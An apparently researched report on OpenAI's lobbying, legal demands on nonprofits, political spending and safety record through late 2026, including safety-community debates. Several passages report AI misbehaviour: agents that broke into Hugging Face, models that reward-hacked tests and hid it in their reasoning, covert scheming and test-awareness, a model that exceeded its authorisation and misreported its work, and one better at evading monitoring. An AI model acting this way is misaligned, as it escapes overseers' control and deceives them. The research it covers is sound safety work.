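No court has ruled on Not For Private Gain's argument either. The attorneys general, who had the clearest right to bring it, negotiated instead. They decided not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told them was accurate, and California expressly reserved all its rights. Neither state was a party to Musk's lawsuit, so the verdict does not stop either from suing if OpenAI breaks the settlement.

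## OpenAI's lobbying and legal demands on its critics

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate AI companies, including OpenAI. He proposed that developers meet licensing and testing requirements before releasing AI models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. He also wanted a new federal agency to license and audit the models.

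A licence is one of the strictest forms of regulation because a company needs permission before it acts. An agency that doubted a model's safety could keep it off the market, whereas a company that only has to publish a safety report can release the model whatever the report says. The licensing proposal would also have burdened small competitors, but it reassured people who worried about AI risk.

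Two years later Altman told senators that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with his earlier proposal for a licensing agency, which would be pointless if it could never delay a release. By then OpenAI had also opposed a state bill milder than what he had asked for in 2023.

### The letter against SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down, but it would not have required them to get a licence. The state could have sued a developer whose failures led to a catastrophe.

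OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21 to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, by then its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that only a "clear federal framework" would help the US stay ahead of rivals such as China. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

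Kwon's argument that the federal government should regulate AI instead of the states was reasonable, since companies sell the same model in every state and the federal government knows much more than California about biological weapons and foreign hackers. But Congress was not close to passing a federal framework, so in practice the alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rules. If Congress had passed a framework later, it could have overridden the state law.

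Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had signed the right-to-warn letter that June, answered Kwon in a public letter. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to help make its powerful systems safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them safely, honestly and responsibly. The company's lobbying therefore disappointed but did not surprise them. They also pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing an actual bill.

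California's legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. OpenAI was one of many opponents, so its letter may have made little difference.

### "Harmonization" and SB 53

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a federal approach that would override state AI laws. At the time, there were almost no federal rules on powerful AI to replace them.

Wiener had meanwhile introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, that would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency. OpenAI already had such a federal agreement, so under its proposal it might have satisfied California's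 requirements without doing anything new.

Kwon later said that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only provided "comments for harmonization with other standards". This may be literally true, but adopting those comments would have greatly weakened the law for the companies it was meant to bind. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

### The subpoenas of 2025

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. In an American lawsuit, lawyers for either side can send one to people who have no part in the case, usually without asking a judge first. Recipients can object or ask the court to cancel it, but a court can punish them for ignoring it. Even an excessive demand can therefore cost a small organisation a lot in legal fees.

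Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit. Most had criticised or campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. The recipients included the San Francisco Foundation; the Future of Life Institute; Encode, a three-person policy group that had worked on SB 53; and the Midas Project, which had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*.

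Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, learned on August 19 that a man was at his door with legal papers. OpenAI asked who had funded the Midas Project and when and how much each donor had given, and it demanded all documents about OpenAI's governance and structure. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also asked for all communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Some of the sources for *The OpenAI Files* had spoken in confidence, so if Johnston had fully complied, OpenAI would have learned which of its former employees were talking to its critics.

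A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, during dinner. OpenAI asked Encode for its documents and communications about SB 53 and the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI". It reportedly asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for material on SB 1047 and on a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

Kwon said OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor who wanted to damage it for his own financial benefit. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring, and the other groups also seemed to oppose it, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. He said using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure.

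OpenAI was entitled to ask at least some of the recipients whether Musk, its opponent in court, was secretly paying for a campaign against it. He had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But a few questions about money would have settled the matter. Johnston said he would happily have answered them, and that his group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Kwon's explanation also does not account for the demands about state legislation, which had little to do with Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable promises.

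James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such broad demands might be appropriate between two huge companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. A judge who had allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's attempt to buy it said in August that he was reconsidering because of the scope of OpenAI's requests. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into the offer that month.

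Several recipients called the subpoenas intimidation, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Outsiders can't know what OpenAI intended, but the subpoenas burdened even groups that did not hand everything over. Every insurer Johnston approached refused to cover his legal risks, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. Encode avoided a large legal bill only because its lawyers worked for free.

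Some of OpenAI's own staff objected in public. Joshua Achiam, who then led the Mission Alignment team, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He kept his job, which counts in the company's favour, but he had described speaking out as "possibly a risk to my whole career".

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife,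 Anna, jointly gave another $25 million.

Leading the Future's biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's law on powerful AI models. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the super PAC spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary, while Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but this was only a partial victory for Leading the Future because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

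Leading the Future did worse in November. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Most of the network's other general election money went to safe seats. By the morning after the election, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Those losses do not show that voters wanted stricter AI laws, since most Republicans backed by either AI network lost that night. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

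### Whose money and whose decision

Watchdogs sometimes treat OpenAI and its executives as one donor. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman and others as together having given more than $180 million to political groups. But OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026) that it had never given money to a super PAC, candidate or campaign. It said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". Leading the Future also denies ever receiving money from OpenAI.

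Nobody has produced a record of OpenAI donating to the super PAC, but the claim that the company had no part in its work is harder to accept in full. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the group. People in AI policy circles also believed that he had picked one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. OpenAI confirmed that the group's founders had consulted Lehane but said he was no longer involved.

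Transformer also obtained text messages from Nathan Leamer, who ran an advocacy group that Leading the Future funded. Leamer named OpenAI as one of four entities that paid for his work and wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". He may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman's money, so the messages do not prove that OpenAI paid, but they show that someone working in the network saw little difference between OpenAI's money and Brockman's. Politicians may not have either.

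OpenAI's employees pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. Ten days after the company's June statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction". Leading the Future had said the couple would donate a second $25 million, but Brockman had no plans to give more, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

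Other employees gave to the opposite side. Inc. (2026) reported that people who listed OpenAI as their employer had given about $220,000 to Bores, Wiener and a third candidate. According to Stan, some staff announced in July that they would jointly give over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. If Brockman's gift did not represent OpenAI, neither did theirs, but a legislator can learn much less about what the company wants from a junior researcher's donation than from its president's.

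### OpenAI's position in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI testified for an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Its representative warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a unified federal framework, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Employees also complained about the company's support for the bill. Within weeks, OpenAI stopped supporting it and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, which requires independent audits.

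Lehane called the new approach "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026). States would pass laws that mirrored one another until they amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. He still warned against "policy creep" and thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

OpenAI changed its position again after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had tried to soften a year earlier. It wanted the law to make developers promptly notify any organisation whose security their models got past, during development or testing, to reach protected systems or data. Fortune (2026) cited an expert who doubted that safety was the company's only motive. New rules can burden competitors, though this one would also have applied to OpenAI's own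 accident.

In September OpenAI backed the independent audits in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A week later Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. He also endorsed four California bills, including one to set up a system of qualified independent assessors and one to screen synthetic DNA orders. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills but said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", which describes its conduct in 2025 too favorably.

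OpenAI has consistently preferred federal rules. Altman asked for a federal agency in 2023, Kwon for a federal framework in 2024, and Lehane for a national law in 2026. Stan (2026) described the industry's whole dispute as one over federal versus state rules in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. But this preference does not explain why Altman went from proposing licences to asking for rules that would not slow his company down, or why OpenAI supported a state law that limited developers' liability.

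Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI retreated from the strict regulation Altman had proposed. In 2026 it returned to supporting binding rules, though the ones Lehane listed in September did not include a licence. It also stopped arguing that states should wait for a federal law. The change on state laws is substantial, and people who distrust OpenAI should give it some weight, but it came after pressure from employees and a serious accident. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, and OpenAI has yet to show that it would keep supporting such a law if regulators used it to delay one of its own models.

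## Arguments in defence of OpenAI's safety work

OpenAI's managers, employees and some outsiders defend its safety work as a whole, although the company usually answers its critics one complaint at a time. They argue that releasing models in steps catches failures while they are small, that OpenAI publishes useful safety research and lets others check its models, and that most of its competitors do worse. They add that it slows down when it needs to, and that the public hears mainly from people who left.

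### Learning from each release

In 2023, Altman argued for iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Pre-release tests always miss something, because no laboratory can foresee what millions of people will do with a model. If a company releases a slightly better model every few months, users will find its faults while it is still too weak to do great harm, and the company can correct them in the next model. Governments and the public also get time to adjust. A company that kept its models secret until it had built a very powerful one would have to get everything right on the first attempt.

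OpenAI had followed a cautious version of this policy with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing the model in four sizes over nine months while looking for signs of misuse. In March 2025, however, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company described that caution as suited to a world in which AGI arrives in one sudden jump, and said it now expected gradual improvements. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that the release had been entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He had a point, because "iterative deployment" can describe both releasing a model in stages and waiting for evidence after each one, and releasing it to everybody and fixing problems afterwards, although the first approach is much safer.

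David Robinson criticised the second kind of policy. He resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He wrote that trial and error, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

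Altman and Robinson both expect failures, but they disagree about whether a company learns from them faster than its models become dangerous. As a made-up example, if every release had a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the risk over 30 releases would be about 26 percent. If the company learned enough from each release to halve the chance for the next, the total risk would stay below 2 percent however many models it released. The example shows how much OpenAI's argument depends on the lessons from one model applying to the next.

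The record supports each of them on different kinds of failure. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, people noticed at once and OpenAI withdrew it within days. During the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were still in a test environment, so no customer could have reported the problem, and the company was slow to recognise it. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), Robinson also said that the defences OpenAI had strengthened after Hugging Face later failed again, when a monitor raised an alarm about a model in training and nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours.

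Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations and airports, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thought that, before building much stronger models, companies should find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

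The comparison with other industries is less one-sided than he suggested. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied every crash, and American nuclear operators set up a shared inspection body only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But an aircraft maker cannot put passengers in a new airliner until a regulator has certified it, and no American law requires similar approval for an AI model. Engineers also have a much better understanding of why a wing stays on than anyone has of why a language model follows an instruction.

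OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. A spokesperson added that the company was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These measures are useful, but they respond to failures that have already happened, which is the habit Robinson was criticising. To answer him, OpenAI would have to show that it can prevent a new kind of serious failure.

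### Research that others can use

In 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's "scientific approach to addressing risk", as Goldman reported. OpenAI has published research that supports this description, including results that reflect badly on its own models.

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A model they were training to write programs that passed a set of tests learned to cheat, for example by making a program quit before the tests could run. The researchers used a second model, GPT-4o, to look for cheating. When GPT-4o saw only what the first model did, it caught about 60 percent of the instances of two common cheats. It caught about 95 percent when it could also read the first model's chain of thought, where the model often stated its plan openly.

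The researchers then tried punishing the model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. It kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to train models directly on how their reasoning looks, even if this makes the models somewhat less useful. The advice is valuable for any company, though following it leaves the reasoning unpolished and so harder to show to customers.

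OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing to pursue some other goal. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues taught o3 and o4-mini a set of rules against deception and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training and counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

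Those are large improvements, but the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. When the researchers made a model less likely to think about being tested, it acted covertly more often. The researchers openly acknowledged that some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they thought they were being tested. One of the researchers, Mikita Balesni, worked at Apollo at the time and was later among the three safety researchers OpenAI fired.

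OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results on the same day in August. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other sold, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more things up. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much too willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks.

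OpenAI invited its closest competitor to look for faults in its models and let it publish them, which few companies do. The exchange was limited because neither company saw the other's training data or unreleased models, and OpenAI had already replaced its older models with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. But it gave customers information that OpenAI's own safety reports had not.

In a more recent case, outside testing changed a model before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, 22 days before the public did. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a version without the separate filters that OpenAI puts around its models. That version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused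 every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably never have received this help, but the model is now safer if a filter fails.

OpenAI's work on monitoring is the best test of how much its safety research protects people, because the company relies on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 25 pages on whether people can monitor the model through its reasoning, and also includes alignment tests by Apollo and the British government's AI institute. Two and a half months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for reporting its results plainly but wrote that the company did not seem to have any plan to fix the problem with monitoring.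 He accepted that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they observed both a model's reasoning and its actions.

OpenAI can therefore argue strongly that it studied the problem honestly, but less strongly that it has the problem under control. Good research also does not excuse the company for failing, by most accounts, to provide the computing power it promised the Superalignment team. OpenAI could have published these papers and still have given long-term safety too little of its budget.

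### How OpenAI compares with its rivals

Some people who distrust OpenAI still prefer it to other AI companies. Rosie Campbell, who testified for Musk at the 2026 trial, conceded that his company xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, which competes with both companies, had made a similar comparison in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems of their own but "at least do something, anything" to assess safety before a release and document what they find.

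The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, has tried to make such comparisons systematic. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts grades companies in six areas: risk assessment, harm from current products, safety frameworks, plans for controlling AI much smarter than people, governance, and disclosure. The table gives the overall grades in the first three editions.

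| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

OpenAI rose from third place to second in the Future of Life Institute's safety ratings, almost level with Anthropic. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, ranked the two in the same order in 2025, giving Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and xAI 18 percent. The two groups used different methods, but both found that OpenAI was among the better companies and that none of them was good. In December 2025 the institute's panel gave no company more than a D for its plans to control AI much smarter than people, and losing control of such AI is the danger the safety community worries about most.

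The grades have several weaknesses as evidence about OpenAI. The experts rely mainly on published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company can earn marks for a well-written rule even if its staff don't follow it. OpenAI's GPT-4o testing would look better to these experts than it did to staff, who felt they had failed at the process even though the testing met the rules. The institute also changed its indicators between editions, which makes OpenAI's rise hard to interpret. All three sets of grades predate the break-in at Hugging Face.

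The institute has its own interests too. It opposes a race to build superintelligence, it once took $10 million from Musk, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. The grades show no obvious bias in Musk's favour, though, since his company xAI did badly in every edition.

Even a fair safety ranking would answer only some of the criticism. It would help customers choose between chatbots and researchers choose between employers, because both need to know which company is more careful. But OpenAI told its early supporters that a nonprofit mission would let it behave better than companies under commercial pressure, and a respectable rank among competitors is much less than that.

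The comparison weakens the idea that OpenAI's failures come only from its leaders' characters. Experimental systems have also got past Anthropic's controls, and Robinson applied his criticism to the other leading laboratories too. If careful people at several companies keep having accidents of the same kind, competition and the difficulty of the problem probably explain many of them. That would be a reason to call for industry-wide rules rather than to trust OpenAI more.

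### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent evidence that OpenAI will slow down is its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex work without human help. OpenAI was releasing models very quickly at the time. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, it launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna a few weeks later, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it had abandoned the October launch, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision.

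Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. The *Journal* reported that in internal tests it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always disclose its actions accurately.

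OpenAI gave up a flagship product just before its annual developer conference, while it was competing hard for customers. Helen Toner's 2023 paper had praised Anthropic for holding back a chatbot, and by the same standard OpenAI had now sent a costly signal of its own. The decision also compares well with the rushed launch of GPT-4o in 2024.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did, and the company was already under scrutiny for agents that had entered other organisations' systems. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved and that was dangerous in a way they would not notice, such as one that could help a few people make a biological weapon.

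The delay was also short, and OpenAI kept releasing other models in the meantime. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety report on an update to those two models, came out on October 7, and its report on GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it had confirmed the cancellation. Customers therefore got a new flagship two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended to release it.

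Seven weeks could be enough to correct a fault in training. But OpenAI reported that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, although it performed about as well on most alignment tests. Poor reporting to users was one of Jain's two reasons for rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra. The replacement may well have been much better than the cancelled model and still slightly worse than the one already on sale. Jain's public explanation included no figures for how far GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or accepted a smaller version of it.

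GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's "high" threshold for AI that improves itself, and it met the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. But OpenAI itself judges whether they are good enough, and Mowshowitz doubted that its measures against self-improvement would be sufficient when it mattered most.

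The cancellation was one of several signs of caution that autumn. OpenAI had paused training on its most advanced models until more safeguards were in place, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. Altman and Dario Amodei had joined calls for the industry to develop AI more slowly. In September, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the main method for training chatbots with human feedback and has long warned about AI risk, joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee.

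Together these steps are better evidence of restraint than anything OpenAI did in 2024 or 2025, but they came within three months of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Slowing down after an accident is sensible, but the safety community had hoped that OpenAI would do so before one happened.

### Hearing mostly from people who left

Defenders of OpenAI can fairly complain that its public reputation depends on a small and unusual group among its thousands of employees, those who resign in protest and then get interviews and invitations to testify. Employees who think the safety work is going well stay, and they usually don't talk to reporters.

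Jain is one of the few current safety leaders the press has quoted defending the company. Explaining the cancellation, she said OpenAI set "an extremely high bar" for the safety and alignment of models it releases to users, Geo News reported. She knows the test results better than any outsider, and she had just rejected a product her employer wanted to sell. But she runs the work she was praising, and OpenAI pays many of its staff partly in equity, which would be worth less if customers or regulators thought its models were unsafe.

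Robinson's conduct shows that outsiders can learn little from what current employees post. Wallstreetcn reported that he posted on X on September 10, 2026, looking for someone to edit OpenAI's safety reports. Anyone who saw the post would have taken him for a satisfied employee. Less than a month later, he told readers of *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken.

Former employees without a grievance are more useful witnesses. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's programming agent, left in 2025 after about a year and wrote that there was no personal drama behind his decision. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, he said safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's online critics. He saw many people working on it, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. Some studied whether AI might seek power or improve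 itself out of control, but in his view this was not the focus. He thought OpenAI should publish much more of this work.

French-Owen's account fits the critics' evidence better than it first appears. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI neglected the long-term problem, not that it had no safety staff. French-Owen, who had no quarrel with the company, also thought it was focused on other things.

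Some former employees who criticise OpenAI also speak well of their work or colleagues there. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he did not regret joining OpenAI and had probably made a positive difference there, though he wished he had left sooner. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", and blamed the pace at which they had to work.

Much of the case against OpenAI also rests on the company's own records rather than on opinions of it. Altman's signature is on the agreement that let OpenAI cancel vested equity, the company's publication dates show how late it released some safety reports, and its own investigators described the break-in at Hugging Face. Employees who think the critics are wrong could help most by supplying similar evidence, such as how much computing power long-term safety research now receives. OpenAI could publish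 that figure without revealing how any model works.

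## How funders, career advisers and researchers changed their dealings with OpenAI

The safety community had given OpenAI money, recruits and cooperation. Refusing to provide these is a better sign of how much trust a company has lost than criticism is, because people give up more by refusing than by criticising. By late 2026, some members of the community were urging staff to leave OpenAI, while others had agreed to work inside its offices.

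### Second thoughts about the 2017 grant

Before the board crisis, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Holden Karnofsky about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky accepted that OpenAI had helped to advance and hype AI, and that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set good precedents, and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, not to boost the company. The transcript that readers quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum is garbled where he ranks the grant, so it is unclear whether he considered it among Open Philanthropy's better grants.

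OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant that some critics blamed for its existence. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the same forum, a commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". The commenter also thought that without the grant OpenAI would have run short of cash sooner, and would either have created its for-profit company before 2019 or raised more from its other backers.

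Another commenter replied that extra money improves a laboratory's chance of a breakthrough because it pays for more attempts. In the commenter's example, each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of success. The grant's defender answered that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the $1 billion its founders had announced. But OpenAI later said it had received $137 million in cash donations in total. If that total includes the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied about 22 percent of it, and under the example's assumptions the grant raised the chance of at least one breakthrough from about 66 to 75 percent.

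The odds in that example are invented, and investors might have provided the money instead. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, recalled that it had raised money with an exciting story and modest milestones. Still, the grant could have helped OpenAI succeed even if OpenAI would have existed without it.

It is also hard to tell what Karnofsky did with the seat. The commenter who had talked to him said he had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. In 2022 somebody asked Karnofsky about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, and he answered that he had not signed one and didn't know whether the company used them. A critic on LessWrong thought he had missed a chance to ask Helen Toner, who had taken over his seat by then, to find out. A journalist exposed the agreements in 2024.

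Other critics saw losing the board seat as the real mistake. On November 18, 2023, the day after the board fired Altman, one forum user still called the grant a good bet but worried that Altman and Greg Brockman would return and remove the safety-minded directors, which is largely what happened. Defenders replied that people should judge the grant by what Open Philanthropy could have known in 2017, and that for a while forecasters had thought Altman might stay out. The defenders have a point, since the seat gave Toner one of the four votes needed to dismiss Altman.

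The $30 million grant to OpenAI may have mattered less than the people who went to work there. One forum user guessed that employees with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, which would far outweigh anything the grant could buy. The same user thought most of them would have joined without it. If this guess is even roughly right, the safety community influenced OpenAI more through career advice than through grants.

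### The 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours publishes career advice and a job board. In 2023 and early 2024 the board included some OpenAI jobs outside safety. Benjamin Hilton, who worked for the charity, wrote in February 2024 that working at an AI lab, "even in non-safety roles", could be the best career step for some readers.

That July, Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) that the charity should stop listing OpenAI altogether. He cited the computing power the Superalignment team never received, the secret exit agreements, Toner's account of Altman's dishonesty, and the former employees who thought OpenAI was not on track to handle AGI. He did not want to cut off all contact with the company and accepted that some people might do good there. But he thought they would need a clear plan, a lot of background knowledge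 and the strength to resist the company's culture, and a public job board does not select for any of these.

Arnold also said he would reconsider if Altman left or, to a lesser degree, if senior leaders admitted what had gone wrong, held Altman accountable and explained what evidence would make them stop building larger models. He said another apology from Altman or a new safety team would not change his mind, because OpenAI could do the minimum needed to look good.

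Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work after that spring's revelations. He said he would keep those listings because the board recommended jobs, not employers. He argued that even a reckless OpenAI would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world would be safer if it succeeded.

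The argument about security is strong because it doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI's intentions, as the argument about safety research at least partly does. Arnold read OpenAI's advertisement for an alignment researcher and thought there was a 60 percent chance that the job was really to make models more capable. Barnes pointed to the team's description of its work, which was about controlling systems too advanced for people to supervise, and said he did not expect such descriptions to be "straightforward lies". He also said it would count against a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or changed its stated goal to something less focused on safety. These were sensible tests because outsiders could apply them. Arnold answered the next day that the compute pledge had already shown how little OpenAI's written statements could be trusted.

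### What the board told applicants

When Arnold wrote his post, the 80,000 Hours job board's note on OpenAI described the company's teams, linked to the charity's article about working at AI companies and mentioned that OpenAI was in the news over its safety work. It did not tell applicants to be wary. On July 5 Barnes added that 80,000 Hours recommended specific OpenAI positions and not necessarily others. On August 8 he changed "recommend" to "post" and added references to "concerns about doing harm" at all three leading laboratories and "concerns around OpenAI's HR practices".

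The term "HR practices" understates OpenAI's threats to cancel equity that people had already earned. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind welcomed the new wording but noticed that it linked to an article about whether staff could talk to regulators, whereas he would have warned a friend about the equity first.

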